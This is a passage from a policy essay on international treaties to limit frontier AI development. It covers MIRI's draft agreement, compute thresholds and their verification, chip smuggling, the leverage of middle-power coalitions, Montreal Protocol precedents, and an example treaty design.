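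The fear of losing control of AI has no equivalent in the landmine case. An army's mines mostly hurt other people, often years later, so the army had little selfish reason to give them up. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would endanger their own country first. Xi's insistence on human control and the new American–Chinese dialogue suggest that both governments take this risk seriously to some degree. But each also fears that the other will build the most powerful system first, which gives both a reason to hurry. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

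### How inspectors could check a limit

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that upper limit.

To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues suggest combining supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Governments would then track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Finally, inspectors would check how the chips were being used. They would need continuing physical access at first because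 remote methods are at an early stage.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than sixteen H100 chips provide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit seems well chosen for the strict threshold, which sixteen chips would need about four years of continuous work to reach if each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. But they would need only about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, so somebody could carry out runs that require approval on unmonitored hardware.

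Smuggling shows how hard it may be to find existing chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites another estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

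Investigators can learn something from public data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI reads the gap as a sign of smuggling. But an estimate whose upper bound is more than five times its lower bound would not satisfy a government worried about a secret project. These failures also come from a system that China did not want to help enforce. If China joined a treaty, its own police could search for chips, though the United States would have to trust what they reported.

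American policymakers are considering technology that would help regulators locate chips. This could help detect smuggling, but regulators could not tell from a chip's location what it is computing, so the technology could replace only part of an inspection.

A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could match one of 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved techniques.

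MIRI thinks restricting research is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It is still the least convincing part of the plan, because a few people can work out a better algorithm in private, whereas a computing cluster needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues themselves call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea.

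A coalition could apply most of these methods on its own territory, but that territory would hold less than a fifth of the world's computing power. The coalition could not send inspectors to the United States or China. AI limits may be easier to verify than a mine ban, but only if the countries with the largest computing sites let inspectors in.

### The case for the two powers going first

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. Other states with significant power over AI development could join later, but the Council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Both founding members could also use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, because neither would trust the other or an international body alone.

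The agreement would aim for worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states. Members would gain access to AI infrastructure, while states that refused to join would face economic sanctions. If a state stayed out and tried to build superintelligence, members would start with export controls and diplomatic pressure, and could escalate to disrupting the project by unspecified means.

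They estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December 2026 suggests that it would now take closer to three. Under an agreement between the United States and China without wider enforcement, developers in the next country would take longer to catch up, perhaps a couple of years.

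The plan is realistic about power and about checking compliance, but weaker on how to get states to adopt it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. But leaders who understand the danger might still disagree about its size or distrust each other too much to stop. The plan would also end the United States' lead in AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors and give governments surveillance powers that they could abuse. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks the alternative may be extinction, but someone who puts the risk from each developer at 4 percent instead of 60 might not.

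The draft's low threshold also makes countries other than the United States and China critical. Mistral used 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for about two months to train Large 4, according to 商傳媒. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times what MIRI would allow. France's consent would therefore matter from the beginning, because a cap as strict as MIRI's would stop its leading developer's main work, while a cap set at the level of the world's best models would barely affect the country.

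### Could other states prepare the ground?

Even if a coalition's treaty did almost nothing on its own, it could become valuable once the United States and China agreed to limits of their own. When those two stopped advancing, the next most advanced country would become the most likely to overtake them. If France, Britain, Japan and others had already accepted limits, the two powers would have less reason to fear a third competitor, and their agreement would last longer.

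Other states could also do some of the technical work in advance by agreeing on definitions, training inspectors and testing monitoring equipment in their own data centres. The United States and China would then have something to adopt if an accident suddenly made them willing. MIRI's plan allows for this, since it begins with confidence-building and transparency and adds stricter limits in stages.

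Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. Governments agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and the agency already had inspectors when the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on them, took effect in 1970. But the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency from the start, so the precedent supports preparing early more than preparing without them.

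A coalition could also do harm. If it chose definitions that suited its own industries, the United States and China might reject them and start again. A strict AI treaty might provoke a joint rejection like the one that met the nuclear ban. Campaigners would have to divide limited money between winning votes in friendly capitals and changing minds in Washington and Beijing.

The two views differ on what would bring the United States and China to an agreement. If MIRI is right, they will agree when their leaders come to see the danger differently, perhaps after an accident or an intelligence warning, and what other states have signed will make little difference. Most other governments would join afterwards. If outside norms matter, American and Chinese negotiators are likely to borrow a coalition's definitions or tests, and to reach agreement sooner on subjects where a coalition already has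 a text.

Timing alone could mislead about the coalition's influence, because a serious accident would push the coalition and the major powers to act at the same time. Drafts and negotiators' accounts would be better evidence, since they could show where the wording came from and which arguments officials used in private. Comparing several subjects would also help, but so far there are only two: the channel for AI incidents, which no coalition treaty had asked for, and the reported understanding on major military action, where disarmament groups had campaigned for human control for more than a decade. Neither subject yet has an agreement detailed enough to show whose work the negotiators used.

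## What leverage a coalition of other states would have

A coalition without the United States and China can bind only its own members by treaty. To change how American and Chinese developers behave, it would have to withhold something they need, such as customers, chips, sites for data centres or public money, or let people sue them for harm.

### Customers

The European Union has gone furthest in using its market this way. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine a developer up to 3 percent of its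 worldwide turnover from August 2026. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

A company will normally accept a rule that costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer makes $5 billion a year in Europe. It would accept tests that cost $500 million, but not a ban on a larger model that it expects to earn $50 billion elsewhere. A coalition that controls access to customers can therefore enforce tests and incident reports more easily than a halt.

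Most leading American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are weak evidence that the code changed how companies behave, because several of them had already published safety frameworks. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside its own American laboratory doesn't need European customers for it.

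In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht thinks the code's safety chapter is effective but doubts that Europe could enforce a rule that became truly burdensome, because the developer would ask the American government for help. Leicht also thinks that regulating foreign companies works best when politicians are not paying attention, and that they now are.

The United States has ways to retaliate. According to CSIS's *The Deal of the ART*, it recently used tariffs to get trade deals in which many Southeast Asian countries cut their own tariffs almost to zero while their exports faced American rates of 18 to 20 percent. The Supreme Court overturned the emergency tariffs behind these deals in February 2026, but the administration planned to replace them under other laws.

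Europe has won a trade confrontation with the United States before. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization. The EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the steel tariffs were a limited measure that broke rules the United States had accepted. An AI coalition would ask for much more, and it could not invoke any rule the United States had accepted.

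### Chips and chip-making machines

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, as MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement notes. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and chemicals, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Withholding Dutch chipmaking machines would work slowly, because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already have. A halt to Taiwanese chip exports or Korean memory exports would reduce supplies within months. If the world's AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales have been, a complete one-year halt would leave developers with about 40 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have had. They could still train at roughly their current scale with the chips they already owned.

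The best evidence that these controls work comes from China. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines from Chinese buyers since 2019, and Japan tightened its controls in 2023. These restrictions have held back Chinese chip-making, though Chinese companies still train models only months behind the best. But both governments acted at the request of the United States, which would be the main target of a coalition's controls.

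The United States could respond by withholding parts, since ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on American military support. According to the Dhaka Courier, a Bangladeshi weekly, Taiwan and eight other partners have recent trade agreements with the United States that require them to help police the flow of technology to third countries.

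China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control in November.

Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". This is probably right about an embargo, but a coalition could ask for something smaller, such as a requirement that buyers of new chips disclose where they install them. This would give future inspectors a record to start from without slowing anybody down, and the United States would find it harder to portray as an attack.

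Even modest controls could weaken the international arrangements that restrict weapons technology. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that governments are undermining these arrangements when they use export controls for purely strategic ends. Members might see a coalition's AI controls as another such use.

### Sites and electricity

A country that hosts data centres can attach conditions to planning permission or a grid connection. Norway, for instance, could require operators to report large training runs and admit inspectors. These conditions would cover any American company that rented computing power there, and would not need American consent.

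This leverage is limited because American companies could do most of their training at home, and other host countries might compete for the investment by applying less scrutiny. A coalition would have more leverage over data centres that serve local customers, because companies often want those close to their users.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has raised the possibility of putting American data centres where they would be easy to attack, so that other countries could hold the United States to a deal. The United States would have to agree to this, so the arrangement would help to enforce a deal but not to obtain one.

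### Public money and the courts

Public investors can refuse to own shares in companies that break a rule. Norway's state oil fund put some pressure on ST Engineering over landmines by doing this, but American technology companies are far larger and have many other investors. They also make up so much of the stock market that the fund would find it hard to exclude them. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The government had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies.

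Governments are also customers, and a health service or army could refuse to buy models that had not passed independent tests. This would probably provoke less retaliation than a rule for the whole market, since governments routinely set terms for their suppliers. It would also have less effect, because a developer could give up those contracts and keep selling to everyone else.

Injured people and their lawyers enforce liability law by bringing claims. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that lets people claim compensation from makers of defective software, including AI, for injury, damaged property or lost data. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

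A European court can seize a developer's assets in Europe, but would need help from American courts to reach assets in the United States. The threat of lawsuits might make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but it is a poor safeguard against a disaster that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody able to sue.

### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out costly

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest example of a treaty that used trade to bring in reluctant countries. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation, and they do the same damage whichever country emits them. If only some countries gave up CFCs, producers could move to the others and export from there.

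UNEP's *Article 4*, the Montreal Protocol's original text on trade with non-parties, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those countries within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later to ban imports of listed products containing them. Members also had to study whether they could restrict imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. Robert Reinstein, an American official who negotiated the article, told ADST, an oral history project on American diplomacy, that it was meant to show countries such as South Korea that they would not benefit commercially from staying out.

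South Korea joined the treaty in 1992. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that Korean production of these chemicals had risen from 36 percent of the country's consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened their access to the American and European markets.

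The trade threat was not enough to bring in most developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, and India and China would not join without financial help. Members then agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten more years to meet the limits. Once India and China had joined, the remaining countries had fewer places to trade. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade measures from that of the fund.

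The threat was credible because carrying it out benefited members. Substitutes for CFCs were more expensive at first, so a Korean refrigerator that still used CFCs could have undercut an American one. Keeping it out protected American manufacturers as well as the ozone layer. Members banned imports of the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990, but they never adopted the widest restriction they had threatened, on goods made with the chemicals. Barrett and Reinstein both say that members never had to impose the restrictions, but this is true only of the one on goods made with the chemicals.

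Above all, the coalition behind the Montreal Protocol included the United States. The country had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, its negotiators argued for the trade restrictions, and the Senate approved the protocol unanimously in March 1988. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty needed eleven ratifications from states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The United States and the European Community each accounted for about 30 percent, according to a State Department paper in the National Security Archive. Without the United States, countries with about 95 percent of the remaining consumption would have had to ratify. Levitsky (1988), in *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, told the White House that American ratification was "necessary for entry into force".

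An AI coalition would have to use the Montreal method against the country that made it work. It would face three other difficulties:

- **Enforcement would hurt the members.** European companies would lose useful tools if Europe banned the best American models, whereas American refrigerator makers gained from a ban on cheaper rivals.
- **AI leaves few traces in other products.** Experts advised against restricting goods made with CFCs because detecting tiny residues would cost more than it was worth. A customs officer would have even less chance of telling whether an engineer had designed a machine with a forbidden model.
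- **There is no ready substitute.** The chemical company DuPont said in 1986 that alternatives to the main CFCs could be on sale within five years. No developer can promise a model that is as capable as the most dangerous ones but safe.

### Plans for a coalition

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should act together because countries without a seat at the table end up on the menu. He wanted different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. This is an argument for independence more than for limits on AI, and a government that wants its own frontier developer may be reluctant to accept a cap on training.

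In 2025, the AI safety company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI proposed the most forceful plan for using a coalition's leverage. Its summary, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, assumes that whoever automates AI research first will gain a lead that nobody can close. Middle powers would then have to ally themselves with the winner and hope that it respected their independence. The plan calls for them to stop the race instead, using inspection rules like those that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI.

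Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from targeted sanctions and embargoes to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Acting together is meant to spread any retaliation across the members. As membership grew, outsiders would lose more by not joining.

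The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada together meet the GDP requirement but have only about 8 percent of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries as large as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, whose governments may care more about access to AI than about stopping it.

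The plan is most vulnerable to separate deals. The United States could offer one member lower tariffs or military protection in return for leaving, and the first to accept would gain the most. Heavy penalties for leaving might deter this, but they would also discourage governments from joining. The plan's own summary says that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. The plan then relies on threats against nuclear-armed states, and few governments would find those threats credible.

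*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, predicts rapid progress only after a crisis. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. It proposes drafting treaty texts now for use after a disaster.

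Governments would settle the main duties, definitions and methods of enforcement in advance. The rest would come in modules they could combine to suit the crisis, such as one for AI-designed biological weapons and another for a financial collapse. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger a particular response, such as reporting a threat. AI safety institutes would have formal powers to respond to emergencies.

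Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. A draft had existed for years before governments were ready to agree. But the United States led the drafting, so a major power took part from the start, as with nuclear inspections.

Wilkinson and colleagues also examine why only some crises produce lasting rules. The financial crisis of 2008 harmed all the major economies, and existing institutions could take on new powers. COVID-19 was just as global, but governments disputed its origin, distrusted expert advice and competed for vaccines. An AI disaster could easily divide governments as COVID-19 did. If an American model helped criminals shut down European hospitals, the United States might blame the criminals and see no need for a treaty.

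Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to control American AI development. In Leicht's view, open attempts to constrain the United States have made AI safety look like a foreign imposition to Americans. Middle powers could instead prepare for misuse, protect workers and strengthen their own economies, which would serve their national interests and might give them more influence later.

Other proposals would have states bargain as close partners of the leading AI powers. Forethought advises middle powers to build factories, robots and chips that complement American AI, instead of frontier models of their own. One option in a separate Chatham House analysis is to commit fully to one superpower in exchange for guaranteed access and security. These strategies may protect a country from being left behind, but they would do little to limit the models. Better defences also cannot protect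 a country from the loss of control that MIRI fears. Leicht's advice is therefore most convincing for governments that worry mainly about misuse and lost jobs.

All these plans come from researchers and campaigners. A treaty would also need a government willing to invite others to sign by a fixed date, as Canada did in 1996.

### When the treaty should take effect

The condition for entry into force decides who can stop a treaty after its adoption.

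| Condition | Precedent | Likely effect in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A number of ratifications | 40 for the landmine ban | Quick to meet, but possibly without any frontier developer inside |
| Ratification by named states | 44 states for the 1996 nuclear test ban | Any named state can block it; the test ban is still not in force |
| A share of the activity | Two-thirds of consumption in the Montreal Protocol | The United States could block it if the share were high |
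| Shares of GDP and population | 20 percent of each in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan | Members have economic weight, but perhaps little computing power |

A threshold based on computing power would have to be low. The United States has about 72 percent of computing power and China about 10, so a treaty that required more than 18 percent could not enter into force unless at least one of them joined. If it required more than 28 percent, the United States would have to join.

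A treaty could avoid this problem by taking effect in stages. Governments agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and added limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that AI develops too fast for governments to wait for limits. Finke would start with restrictions and have governments agree on when to relax them later.

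The Montreal Protocol also offers a way to keep technical limits up to date. Members can vote to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, and the change binds every member after six months. In practice, they have made these changes by consensus. Only new chemicals or new articles need fresh ratifications. An AI treaty could adjust its computing thresholds in the same way if governments were willing to be bound by future votes.

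### Benefits and partial membership

Members of the Montreal Protocol had access to each other's markets, and poorer members could also draw on its fund. An AI coalition could offer members shared testing facilities, cheaper computing power or help with cyber defence. Offering access to the best models would be harder, since American and Chinese companies control them.

The Montreal Protocol also let members trade as usual with a non-party that proved it was obeying the limits. Reinstein recalled that this applied only to Colombia. For AI, a similar clause could let an American company sell in member countries if it passed their tests, even though the United States had not joined. This would give companies a reason to comply without asking an American president to endorse the treaty, but it would also remove one of the United States' reasons for joining.

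### How states could leave

Finke designs exit terms for a treaty that caps the computing power used in AI training, and assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed it. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse.

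Deciding when it is safe to raise the cap is difficult. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final years preparing to race ahead. Members could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. Expert agreement would be a more accurate guide, though governments might not accept it. None of the eight treaties or treaty systems in Finke's survey states the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should end.

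A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke has in mind an outside state that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

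These terms would not suit a coalition without the United States and China. Outsiders would be ahead of its members from the first day, so any member could claim that the event had already happened. A longer notice period would make it harder for the United States to persuade a member to leave suddenly. But the landmine withdrawals suggest that governments leave early if they fear being trapped, so a very long notice period could prompt members to leave sooner.

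### An example treaty

Suppose the EU and its members, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil agreed on the following terms, which combine several of these choices.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| First stage | Developers must pass tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons before selling a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in a member country |
| Second stage | A cap on training runs, once members hold two-thirds of the world's AI computing power |
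| Entry into force | Ten ratifications, from states with 20 percent of world GDP |
| Outsiders | Their companies can sell in member countries if they pass the same tests |
| Benefits | One test is valid in every member country, and a fund helps members hit by trade retaliation |
| Changes | Two-thirds of members can adjust the thresholds, with effect after six months |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice, with a review of the treaty every five years |

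The first stage could begin without the United States or China, because the coalition's members produce more than a quarter of the world's GDP. An American company would have its new model tested at one approved institute, say in London. If the model passed, the company could sell it in every member country. If the model gave useful help to someone building a biological weapon, the company would have to fix it or lose its customers in those countries. Fixing it would usually be cheaper, and the company would probably sell the safer version in the United States too.

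This part of the treaty could reduce misuse, and an American company might even prefer one test to six. It would do much less about other dangers:

- **Models that stay in the laboratory.** The treaty would not require a test if a company used a far more capable model only for its own research in California.
- **Downloadable models.** The test applies only to sales, so a Chinese company could avoid it by publishing a model's weights for free.
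- **Pressure on one member.** The United States could threaten South Korea with tariffs or hint at withdrawing troops. The fund might cover lost exports, but no other member could replace American protection against North Korea.
- **The cap itself.** The second stage could not begin without the United States, because all other countries together have much less than two-thirds of the computing power.

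The cap would therefore remain a prepared text of the kind Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. If the United States joined after a serious accident, its 72 percent would be enough to activate the second stage, even without China. But American leaders would be unlikely to accept a cap that left Chinese companies free to continue, so they would probably insist on changing the threshold to require China too.
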